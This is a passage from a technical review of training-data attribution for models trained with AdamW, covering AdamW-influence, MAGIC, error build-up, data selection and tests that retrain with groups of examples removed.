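Removing the example lowers $m$, which makes the next updates smaller. It also lowers $v$, which makes them larger, because AdamW divides by the square root of $v$. The effect on $v$ fades more slowly than the effect on $m$, so the parameter falls behind its value in the original run for 13 updates and then starts to catch up. It catches up completely to first order, but stays about $0.13\eta$ behind in the exact replay, because halving the gradient lowers its square by 75%, whereas the first-order calculation lowers it by 100%. The SGD formula omits both $m$ and $v$, so its prediction is 16 times too large after one update and four times too large after 100.

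AdamW also divides each parameter's update by its own scaling factor, so an SGD formula puts too much weight on parameters with large gradients. Ding and colleagues had already measured this mismatch over single updates.

Deng and colleagues' own formula, AdamW-influence, follows the parameters and both averages together. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of example $z$ removed from the batch at step $s$, and let a dot mean the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha=0$. All the derivatives are zero before step $s$. The batch gradient then changes by

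$$\dot g_s=-\frac1B\nabla L(z,\theta_s),\qquad \dot g_k=H_k\dot\theta_k\quad(k>s).$$

At step $s$, the example's share disappears and the divisor $B$ stays the same. After that, the gradients change only because the parameters have moved. From step $s$ onwards,

$$\begin{aligned}\dot m_k&=\beta_1\dot m_{k-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_k,\\ \dot v_k&=\beta_2\dot v_{k-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_k\,\dot g_k,\\ \dot\theta_{k+1}&=(1-\eta_k\lambda)\,\dot\theta_k-\eta_k\left(\frac{\dot{\hat m}_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k}}-\frac{\hat m_k\,\dot{\hat v}_k}{2\,\hat v_k^{3/2}}\right).\end{aligned}$$

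Products and divisions are elementwise, except for $H_k\dot\theta_k$, and the last line leaves out AdamW's tiny constant $\varepsilon$. The predicted removal effect is $\nabla L(q,\theta_T)\cdot\dot\theta_T$. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) derived an equivalent recurrence to study how one batch can cause a jump in the loss several steps later.

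The first-order approximation is least accurate on the first update of a run whose optimizer averages start at zero. That update depends only on the sign of each parameter's gradient, so the two terms in the bracket cancel and the predicted shift from that update is zero. But removing an example reverses the update to every parameter for which that example decided the sign of the batch gradient.

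### Cost and random masking

Like the data value embeddings of Wang and colleagues, AdamW-influence works backwards from the end of the run and replaces each Hessian with products of gradients. Its running matrix covers the parameters and both of AdamW's moving averages, so it is three times as wide as theirs, and the calculation takes three times the memory and computation. Each example's final embedding is no larger than in their method.

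The matrix is still far too large for a language model, and the random compression that data value embeddings use doesn't work here because it mixes parameters that AdamW scales separately. Suppose two parameters have gradients of 4 and 0.2, and AdamW divides them by 4 and 0.2, so that both move equally. A random projection might store only the sum, 4.2, and no single division can recover the two moves. Deng and colleagues instead keep only a random subset of the parameters, so each gradient can still be scaled using its own averages. For language models, they average the scores from ten random subsets.

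### Replays with one example removed

Deng and colleagues trained two small networks on a tenth of MNIST for one epoch, or 78 updates, and removed 200 images one at a time. They also trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text for 48 updates and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on instructions for 64 updates, and removed 50 examples from each. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, averaged over hundreds of queries. The SGD column uses data value embeddings, the fast form of Hara and colleagues' method.

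| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
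| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer improved every correlation, but the correlations at high learning rates stayed low. For the fully connected network at $10^{-3}$, the corrected formula still ranks images only slightly better than chance. That is an ordinary learning rate for such a network, and Deng and colleagues used it in their data-selection experiments. AdamW moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate in one update. At $10^{-5}$, no parameter could move more than about 0.0008 in 78 updates, so the network cannot have learned much. The high correlations for the MNIST networks therefore come from runs in which the networks hardly changed.

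The GPT-2 result at $10^{-5}$ is more useful because that is a realistic learning rate for fine-tuning. It also shows that the optimizer still matters at a low learning rate, since the SGD formula reached only 0.480.

Runs trained with SGD separate the effect of a mismatched optimizer from the effect of the learning rate. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the SGD formula scored 0.939 and AdamW-influence scored 0.447, so AdamW-influence does better only when it matches the optimizer used in training. But the SGD formula's score fell to 0.349 when the learning rate rose to $10^{-2}$.

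In a separate set of GPT-2 runs on longer blocks of text, Deng and colleagues doubled the data, which raised the number of updates from 48 to 96. The correlation barely changed at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, going from 0.810 to 0.785, but fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at $10^{-4}$. The OPEN-1B run was far longer and had a higher peak learning rate than any of these runs.

The Llama results are harder to interpret. The schedule had 100 warm-up steps but the run lasted only 64, so the learning rate never reached two thirds of its nominal value. The correlation of 0.276 was therefore measured at an average rate of about $2\times10^{-6}$, which is low even for fine-tuning. The run also clipped its gradients, scaling down any batch gradient whose norm exceeded a threshold. The recurrence doesn't account for clipping, so some of the shortfall may come from a further configuration error.

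### Single removals in models of up to 7 billion parameters

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the same researchers, ran the test on larger models. They trained three pretrained models on 512 blocks of Wikipedia text for 16 updates, with a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They removed 50 blocks one at a time and measured the effect on 64 queries. Because the effects were so small, they stored numbers in 32 bits, turned off a faster but less precise multiplication mode, and made the hardware add in a fixed order.

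| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 8,192 per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 512 per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| MAGIC (exact derivative) | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |

A dash means that the method needed more memory or disk space than one machine had. Masking reduced accuracy considerably, but it reduced the running time by a much larger proportion. Scoring the GPT-2 queries took 28 seconds with the larger masks and 1,137 seconds with all the parameters.

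In the GPT-2 column, MAGIC did no better than AdamW-influence, even though AdamW-influence replaces the Hessians and MAGIC does not. The replacement therefore seems to have added little error on this run, and most of the remaining error must come from treating removal as a tiny change or from noise in the replays. The difference of 0.012 between the two methods is not meaningful with 50 removals from one run.

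SOURCE did well on GPT-2 although it averages over positions within a segment, probably because its four segments were only four steps long. On Qwen it scored 0.275, much worse than the influence function's 0.434. With only one run and 50 removals per model, it is hard to tell whether SOURCE really does worse on larger models.

### How errors build up

Let $e_k$ be the true shift in the parameters at step $k$ minus the predicted shift $\dot\theta_k$. Each update adds a new error $r_k$, the part of its response that isn't linear, and carries the old error forward:

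$$e_{k+1}\approx(I-A_k)\,e_k-r_k .$$

Here $A_k$ is the rate at which the size of update $k$ changes as the parameters move. Deng and colleagues estimate the new error in parameter $i$, up to a constant, as

$$|r_{k,i}|\sim\eta_k\left(\frac{\|\dot\theta_k\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{k,i}}}+\frac{[H_k\dot\theta_k]_i^2}{\hat v_{k,i}}\right).$$

The first term arises because the curvature changes as the parameters move, and the second because AdamW squares the gradients. Both contain the square of the predicted shift. If the learning rate falls to a tenth and nothing else changes, the predicted shift falls to about a tenth and its square to a hundredth. Multiplying by $\eta_k$, which is also a tenth as large, brings the error added at each step down to a thousandth. That error is then a hundred times smaller relative to the effect it distorts. A longer horizon adds more of these errors and gives the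 earlier ones more steps to grow.

The MNIST replays are consistent with this account. When Deng and colleagues ranked images only against others in the same batch, the ranking was almost perfect for batches near the end of the run, at all three learning rates they tried. It got worse for earlier batches, and the decline was larger at higher learning rates. The figure of 0.205 at $10^{-3}$ therefore doesn't show the large difference between late and early examples.

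Liu and Li tested how the error depends on the size of the change by training pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 that differed in a single batch gradient and then trained on identical data. In a network with smooth activation functions, halving the change cut the error to a quarter at every horizon up to 12 steps. In a network with ReLU units, which switch off when their input is negative, this held only for the first step. After 12 steps, halving the change roughly halved the error, so the error barely shrank relative to the effect. Even a small shift can switch some units on or off, and a derivative taken along the parent run can't account for that.

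Despite these errors, following the changes through later steps ranked their effects better than measuring only the first step. Liu and Li ranked 12 full-sized changes by the largest effect each had on the loss within 12 steps. The first-order prediction had a rank correlation with this true order of 0.888 in the ReLU network and 0.762 in the smooth one, while the exact effect after one step reached only 0.545 and 0.566. This is a serious problem for using scores such as first-order in-run Data Shapley to predict removal effects, because even a perfect one-step score would miss much of the effect in later steps.

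The effects of some early removals may be impossible to predict with any first-order method. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches without any random variation. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough for the two copies to reach different solutions separated by a region of higher loss. A similar change after 0.5% of training had much less effect. Training was more stable with a longer warm-up and less stable with Adam. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so the worst-case bounds for unrolled formulas may be too pessimistic.

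Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable in these experiments. This may be why, at $10^{-4}$, AdamW-influence reached 0.734 on GPT-2 but only 0.294 on the fully connected network, which started from random parameters. Kwok and colleagues' result also means that Deng and colleagues' finding of small system error may not apply to long replays from very early checkpoints, where a rounding difference could have as much effect as a missing example.

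### Estimating the error without retraining

Adding up $r_k$ over the rest of the run estimates the total error for each example, using only quantities from the parent run. To check this estimate, Deng and colleagues removed each of the 4,992 MNIST images in turn, for both networks and at learning rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error in the parameters.

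Experimenters could therefore use the estimate before retraining to identify examples with unreliable scores, or to find how far back from the end of a run the scores remain usable. If they can run only a few restarts, they could use them to test high-scoring examples with large estimated errors.

The formula can't supply an error bar because it gives the error only up to an unknown constant, and in the parameters instead of the query loss. A large error in parameters that the query doesn't depend on would be harmless. Part of the correlation may also arise because early examples have longer horizons and larger errors. An estimate based only on the number of remaining steps might therefore do fairly well, but Deng and colleagues don't report that comparison.

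The estimate also leaves out the error that comes from squaring the example's own gradient when it enters $v$. In the one-parameter case above, the loss has no curvature, so the estimate would be almost zero, but this squaring made the first-order prediction wrong by $0.13\eta$. Liu and Li's version of the error formula has a separate term for this error. The term grows with the square of the example's share of the batch gradient, so it matters most for small batches and for examples with very large gradients.

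### Choosing data with a limited look-ahead

If predictions get worse with the horizon, it may be better to choose training data by looking only a few steps ahead. Deng and colleagues tested this on MNIST. At each training step, they drew 64 images, predicted how much each would reduce the loss on held-out images $K$ steps later, and trained on the best 32. They tried $K = 2$, 5, 10 and 25. Test error was lowest with $K = 5$ at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, $K = 10$ at $10^{-3}$ and $K = 25$ at $10^{-4}$.

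Deng and colleagues explain the trend as a tradeoff: a longer look-ahead captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more error. The trend fits that explanation, but a low learning rate also slows training, so an example's effect takes more steps to develop. The best look-ahead could therefore have risen even if the formula were perfect. The longest look-ahead they tried was 25, so the best value at $10^{-4}$ may be higher.

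They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on a mixture of instructions and measured perplexity on a question-answering task, where lower is better. Keeping half of each batch with a two-step look-ahead gave a perplexity of 1.886 with AdamW-influence and 2.029 with the SGD formula. Scoring all the data on a completed run and then retraining on the best half gave 1.957 with AdamW-influence and 2.152 with TracIn. Matching the influence formula to the optimizer therefore helped with data selection as well as in the replays. *OptiSelect* (2026) reports that whether data selection helps at all depends on the optimizer.

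Scoring during training has a less clear advantage over scoring a completed run. When Deng and colleagues kept 80% of the data instead of half, the advantage shrank to 0.006, well within the variation between runs. The shorter horizon also isn't the only difference, because scoring during training uses the current model, whereas scoring a completed run fixes the selection in advance.

As with LESS, a method's success at selecting training data is weak evidence that it accurately predicts the effect of removing examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model and dropped the half of each batch whose gradients had the lowest dot products with those of the target task, scoring each layer separately. This lowered perplexity from 6.31 to 5.11 without any look-ahead or correction for AdamW.

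## Exact derivatives tested by removing groups of examples

The exact derivative in the *dattri-LLM* comparison came from MAGIC, a method that Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced. Researchers have tested it mostly by removing groups of examples.

Ilyas and Engstrom fix every random choice in training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. The final query loss then depends only on the example weights $w_i$, where $w_i=1$ is normal training and $w_i=0$ removes example $i$. MAGIC therefore predicts how a removal would have changed one particular model, rather than the average change over seeds. Restarting from a checkpoint also measures the change in one particular model.

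### Differentiating through every update

Let $s_t=(\theta_t,m_t,v_t)$ be the parameters and AdamW's two running averages before step $t$, and let $h_t$ be the update, so that $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$. MAGIC works backwards from the query, as Hara and colleagues did for SGD, but it follows the averages as well as the parameters:

1. Set a vector $u_T$ to the derivative of the query loss with respect to the final state. Its entries for the two averages are zero, because the loss depends only on the parameters.
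2. Go back to the last step, $t$, and load $s_t$ and its batch. For each example in the batch, subtract $\partial(u_{t+1}\cdot h_t)/\partial w_i$ from the example's score.
3. Compute $u_t=\partial(u_{t+1}\cdot h_t)/\partial s_t$, then repeat from the second instruction for the step before.

The subtraction makes a positive score mean that the example helped. The predicted effect of removing a set $S$ is the sum of its members' scores:

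$$R(S)\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial L(q,\theta_T)}{\partial w_i}.$$

With the averages included, saving every state of OPEN-1B would take about 1,300 terabytes. MAGIC therefore uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY saves a few states and recomputes the others by training again from the nearest earlier saved one. In its simplest form, it saves the state at the start of each half of the run, then splits the second half in the same way, and so on until it reaches the last steps. After differentiating those steps, it deletes their states and moves to the part before. For OPEN-1B, this would require storing a few dozen states at a time, or about half a terabyte, and computing up to 16 extra runs' worth of training steps. Splitting the run into more parts at each stage reduces computation but requires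 more storage.

*Bergson*, an open-source library of attribution methods (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), includes a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps and whose storage grows with the square root of that number. One could do this for OPEN-1B by saving every 285th state and recomputing each stretch of 285 steps once.

Ilyas and Engstrom report that, in practice, each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, a query took 15 minutes on one processor, less time than TRAK or an EK-FAC influence function needed for a single query. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while that of the other two methods hardly grows.

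### Why training has to be smooth

An exact derivative accurately predicts the effect of removing an example only if it stays roughly constant as the example's weight falls from 1 to 0. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often fails this condition so badly that the derivatives are infinite. AdamW is one cause, because it divides by $\sqrt v$, whose slope, $1/(2\sqrt v)$, grows without limit as $v$ approaches zero. MAGIC's version of the optimizer divides by $\sqrt{v+\varepsilon_{\text{root}}}$ instead. With $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}=10^{-6}$, the slope can't exceed 500.

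This constant changes the training run as well as the calculation, so the exact scores describe a model trained with it. Anyone explaining an existing model trained without it would have to accept scores for a slightly different run. A large value also interferes with learning. With $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}=10^{-4}$, the divisor is never below 0.01, so parameters with much smaller gradients barely move.

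To find other changes that help, Engstrom and colleagues train a model three times: on the original data, on slightly altered data, and on data altered twice as much. Training is smooth for a parameter if each half of the alteration moves it in the same direction. They average this agreement over all parameters, giving more weight to those that move most. Training ResNet-9, a small image classifier, became smoother when they widened the network, normalized each layer's values before its nonlinearity instead of after, and scaled down the final output. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

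Ilyas and Engstrom also found a simpler remedy. They train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, which amounts to restarting from an early checkpoint. MAGIC then can't score the data from those first steps. The remedy fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that runs are least stable at the very beginning.

Even when training is smooth, extrapolating the derivative linearly to full removal still causes error, as in the earlier three-step example.

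### Random removals

Ilyas and Engstrom measured the LDS by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining from the same initial parameters, with the same data order. They trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on about 300,000 instructions. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Older methods reached 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, while the scores from TRAK and EK-FAC did not have the right order of magnitude. MAGIC's predictions matched retraining less closely as the removed share grew to 20%.

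Quirke and colleagues repeated the test with their own code. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and measured the effect on 50 queries. To remove a text, they set the weight of its loss to zero, which leaves the other batches and their order unchanged.

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar, an influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

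The replication is strong evidence that MAGIC works for random removals from a fine-tuning run. The gap between MAGIC and SOURCE is harder to interpret, because all the retraining runs used the same data order, while SOURCE estimates an average over orders.

Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly biosecurity text. They scored each token by its effect on the loss on a set of biosecurity questions. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised that loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This shows that the highest-scoring tokens included tokens that helped lower the loss, but it doesn't show how accurately MAGIC predicted the size of the effect.

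In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (not the HYDRA team) measured how the LDS changes with the share of examples removed. They retrained each model 300 times at each share.

| Model | Training steps | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 2,000 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| Language model with 92 million parameters | 256 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

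The language model was fine-tuned from a pretrained checkpoint with a peak learning rate of only $5\times10^{-6}$, so its parameters moved little and the effects of removals were nearly linear. ResNet-9 learned far more during its run, and the linear prediction became less accurate as more images were removed. ResNet-9's LDS at 1% is lower than the 0.96 that Ilyas and Engstrom measured for a ResNet-9 run of 600 steps. The longer run may explain the difference, but other training settings differed too.

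Random removals are an easy case for a sum of scores, since a random 1% of the training set includes both copies of a duplicated image only about once in 10,000 draws. These tests therefore provide little evidence about how well the sum predicts the effect of removing related examples together.

### Sharing backward passes among queries

Chen and colleagues mainly aimed to score many queries without a separate backward pass for each. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from any weighted sum of query gradients gives the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. They run fewer passes than there are queries, then estimate each query's scores as the best-fitting combination of the results.

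Finding the best fit requires the dot product of each query's unknown scores with the measured ones, which forward-mode differentiation can compute. This technique follows a chosen change in the example weights forwards through training to find the resulting shift in the final parameters. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) explains that the technique needs little extra memory because it doesn't have to revisit earlier states. If the change in the weights is proportional to the measured scores, the dot product of the parameter shift with a query's gradient gives the value needed for the fit.

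Their two methods differ in how they choose the combinations. MAGE chooses them to recover as much of the whole table of scores as possible, so it favours queries with large scores. SPELL gives every query equal importance. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed.

| Backward passes | ResNet-9, MAGE | ResNet-9, SPELL | Language model, MAGE | Language model, SPELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
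| 50 | 0.236 | 0.335 | 0.298 | 0.393 |
| 100 | 0.343 | 0.454 | 0.434 | 0.545 |

SPELL did better than any other practical method tested, but sharing passes among queries makes it much less accurate. On ResNet-9, 100 passes can give either an LDS of about 0.9 for 100 queries or an average LDS of 0.45 for all 500. Each shared pass also needs its own forward-mode pass.

MAGE's results show that a small total error can hide large errors on individual queries. In a test with 1,000 image queries and 500 passes, its error over the whole table was 0.45%, but its average error per query was 45%. A quarter of the queries accounted for 99% of the table's total squared size, and MAGE recovered those almost perfectly but recovered little about queries with small scores. The length of a query's gradient predicted the size of its scores almost exactly, so researchers can check for this imbalance before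 running any passes.

### MAGIC on models learning arithmetic

Most of these runs were short or started from a pretrained model. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters that learned two-step arithmetic from scratch. The main model, with 152 million, trained on equal amounts of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats, or families:

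- Worked examples set out a problem and each step of its solution, in the same format as the test.
- Primitive facts are separate calculations, such as $88\times2=176$, with no result carried into the next.
- Verbal procedures describe the steps in English.
- Code traces write the steps as lines of code.

Some training problems involved multiplying and then adding, but none involved adding and then multiplying. The test consisted of 200 problems of the second kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them, while the main model solved all 200 after a third of its training.

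### Overflow across a full run

Lee and colleagues first applied MAGIC to a full training run of 30,518 steps on an 86-million-parameter model. The vector $u$ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. At 0.5% per step, a vector that starts at length one exceeds the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can hold, about $3.4\times10^{38}$, after some 18,000 steps, which would leave the earliest 40% of the run without usable scores. In the actual run, 44.7% of the blocks (stretches of 512 tokens) had infinite or undefined scores.

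*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and Schoenholz, 2021) describes the same failure in physics simulations and recurrent neural networks. The derivative explodes when the matrices for the separate steps tend to stretch small changes. A number format with a wider range would not solve the problem, because the largest finite score was already $5.5\times10^{30}$, and removing one block can't change the loss by anywhere near that much. Such a derivative may be correct for a tiny change in a block's weight, but it is useless for predicting the effect of removing the block.

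Lee and colleagues then shortened $u$ whenever it grew too long. This clipping made every score finite but shrank the scores of early blocks relative to those of later blocks, so the results were no longer derivatives. The LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. With only 12 removed subsets per seed, a result near 0.2 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.7. This range excludes near-perfect agreement, but the clipped scores could still be useful.

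Raising $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$ to $10^{-4}$ or more left the model unable to solve any test problem. Clipping the ordinary gradients during training and switching to the Muon optimizer each preserved learning. But no tested setting combined successful learning with stable scores for the full run.

### Short windows from a checkpoint

Attribution windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues trained for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints of the main model, making two passes over 25,600 blocks that the parent run had not yet reached. They computed MAGIC scores for these steps only. They then restarted from the same checkpoint 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks, and measured the effect on eight queries.

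| Checkpoint step | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The effects were tiny. In the first window, the query loss was 0.342, and removing 1% of the blocks typically changed it by less than 0.0003. In the last window, the typical change was 0.000006, only a few times the precision of the measurement. An LDS of 0.991 for such small changes shows how precise a replay can be. The small changes also mean that the test stayed within the range where a linear prediction should work.

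The 86-million-parameter models showed how quickly this agreement can disappear.

| Blocks per batch | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.90–0.99 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |

The three rows with 256 blocks per batch are fair evidence that longer windows hurt the estimates, although a longer window also uses more data or repeats it more often. The decline fits Deng and colleagues' account, in which errors build up over the steps after a removal, but they leave open how their full analysis would extend to MAGIC.

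The effect of batch size is much less clear. Every window with 512 blocks per batch at this model size lasted only 25 steps, and Lee and colleagues didn't run the 100-step version that would separate the effect of batch size from that of window length. The window with 128 blocks per batch did better than the worst 100-step window with 256. They therefore don't name either factor as the main cause.

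How far back the scores remain accurate depends on the model and the training settings, so the results also don't imply a general limit of 100 or 200 steps. MAGIC accurately predicted the effects of removing examples over 600 and 2,000 steps of ResNet-9 training, using recipes with features that make training smoother. Each new set-up therefore needs its own retraining test.

The windows were also new continuations, not slices of the parent run. The parent run used 64 blocks per batch and a peak learning rate of 0.0003 that fell steadily. The windows used 512 blocks per batch and a constant learning rate of 0.0002 after a short warm-up. The high LDS values therefore apply to the blocks' effects in the continuations, and the parent run's updates remain untested. The one reported window with 64 blocks per batch, on the smaller model, had an LDS of only 0.08, but it also had more steps than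 the windows with larger batches.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks with a gradient dot product at each window's starting checkpoint. The LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows of the smaller model, and 0.21 and 0.13 in two windows of the larger one. MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99 on the same removals. The dot products didn't predict the effect of removing blocks, even though their rankings looked plausible, with arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful.

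This baseline is weak because it omits AdamW's scaling and all the later steps, and it uses one checkpoint where TracIn would normally use several. Lee and colleagues also planned to test SOURCE, but it exceeded their 24-hour limit while processing its first segment. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a cheaper approximation could match MAGIC over a short window. On the 16-step GPT-2 run in *dattri-LLM*, SOURCE had come fairly close to matching MAGIC.

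### Rankings across runs

Scores that were accurate for one run barely predicted the scores for another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or $\varepsilon_{\text{root}}$. Rank correlations between pairs of windows ranged from −0.010 to 0.091. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance. This limits the value of a block ranking for choosing data for a new run.

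Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate scores over many seeds would predict the average effect of a removal. That could take many runs here, each with its own training and a backward pass for every query. If two runs' scores correlate at 0.05, then by a standard formula for averaging noisy measurements, the average over 20 runs would correlate at about 0.7 with the true average.

Family-level patterns did carry over. Lee and colleagues took the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and the 5% with the most harmful. For each group, they divided each family's share of the group by its share of all blocks. A ratio of 1 is what chance would produce. To test the families by deletion, they started from the checkpoint where the model solved 17 problems, removed one arithmetic family (3,200 of 25,600 blocks), and trained on the rest for eight epochs. For web text, they removed the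 same number of blocks, a quarter of the web text. They ran each deletion with three seeds.

| Removed | Share among most helpful | Share among most harmful | Problems solved after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
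| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after random removal. The result was the same on the smaller model. Worked examples were the only family in the test's format, so removing them may have kept the model from learning how to lay out an answer, as well as how to combine two operations.

Primitive facts provide a better test of arithmetic itself, since they share neither the format nor the chained steps. After they were removed, the model solved 22 fewer problems than after random removal. Removing them also left less arithmetic in the data than random removal did (43% instead of 50%), but removing verbal procedures reduced that share equally and the model solved only four fewer problems. The gain from removing web text is less informative because the removal raised the share of arithmetic to 57%.

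The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by how much deleting each one raised the loss as by their share of the most helpful blocks. This match would occur by chance once in 24 times, so it is only modest evidence. The families' shares of the most harmful blocks also give the same order, so helpfulness can't explain the match. These shares measure how strongly a family's blocks move the loss in either direction. Each family's average score was small and changed sign between windows, so adding up the scores of the worked examples would not have shown that the model needed them.

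### Groups of related examples

Adding up scores assumes that the effect of removing one example doesn't depend on which others are missing. The three-step example shows two ways this assumption fails. Its exact derivatives are 0.75 each for A and C, so the predicted effect of removing both is 1.5. When both are removed, B's update alone leaves the parameter at 0, and the query loss rises by 3.375.

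1. The sum of the derivatives treats the query loss as a straight line. Removing A or C alone shifts the final parameter by −0.5. If the shifts added up to −1, the curvature of the query loss would add $\tfrac12(1)^2=0.5$ and bring the prediction to 2.
2. The shifts don't add up either. C's update halves whatever shift A caused, so A's contribution is twice as large when C is missing. The true shift is −1.5, which accounts for the remaining 1.375.

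Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for the curvature of the query loss. They start from the classical influence function, with every derivative taken at the trained model. For a group $S$,

$$R(S)\approx\frac1N\,\nabla L(q)^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_q\,u_S,\qquad u_S=\sum_{i\in S}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i),$$

where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query loss. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second contains a term $u_a^\top H_q u_b$ for every pair of examples, which is positive when removing them would shift the model in similar directions. Removing a set of similar helpful examples therefore does more damage than the sum predicts, and removing similar harmful ones brings less benefit. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples interact positively if their labels agree and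 negatively if they differ.

They tested the formula by retraining from scratch without groups of similar examples, on six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9. The correction improved the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects in every case, by up to 0.67. Summed scores from TracIn and TRAK did about as well as the uncorrected influence function. An earlier correction, which is meant to predict how the parameter shifts combine, was unstable.

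Interactions also matter when choosing data to add. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instructions to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks. Average performance was 66.9 when the selection method included the interaction term, 63.0 when examples were chosen at random, and 57.3 when those with the highest individual scores were chosen. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so much of a selection based on individual scores is redundant.

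The correction does not help when the model has converged and duplicates can fully replace each other. In the earlier case with two copies in every batch, the exact derivative for each copy after 100 steps is about 0.000000004, but removing both raises the query loss by 0.5. The loss is almost flat near full weight, so its slope and curvature there are both close to zero.

MAGIC alone can't supply even the interaction term, because it computes each example's effect on the query loss, not the shift in the parameters. A forward-mode pass would give the predicted parameter shift for one chosen group, but it takes at least as much computation as retraining without that group, which measures the effect directly.

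## Restarting from the finished model

Many developers publish a model's final parameters without earlier checkpoints or optimizer state. Someone who has those parameters and the training data can still run a restart test by training the finished model a little further, once on all the data and once with an example removed, added or reweighted. The optimizer's running averages start empty, which disturbs the first steps of both runs in the same way.

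Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, point out that further training measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, while retraining measures what the example contributed to the model.

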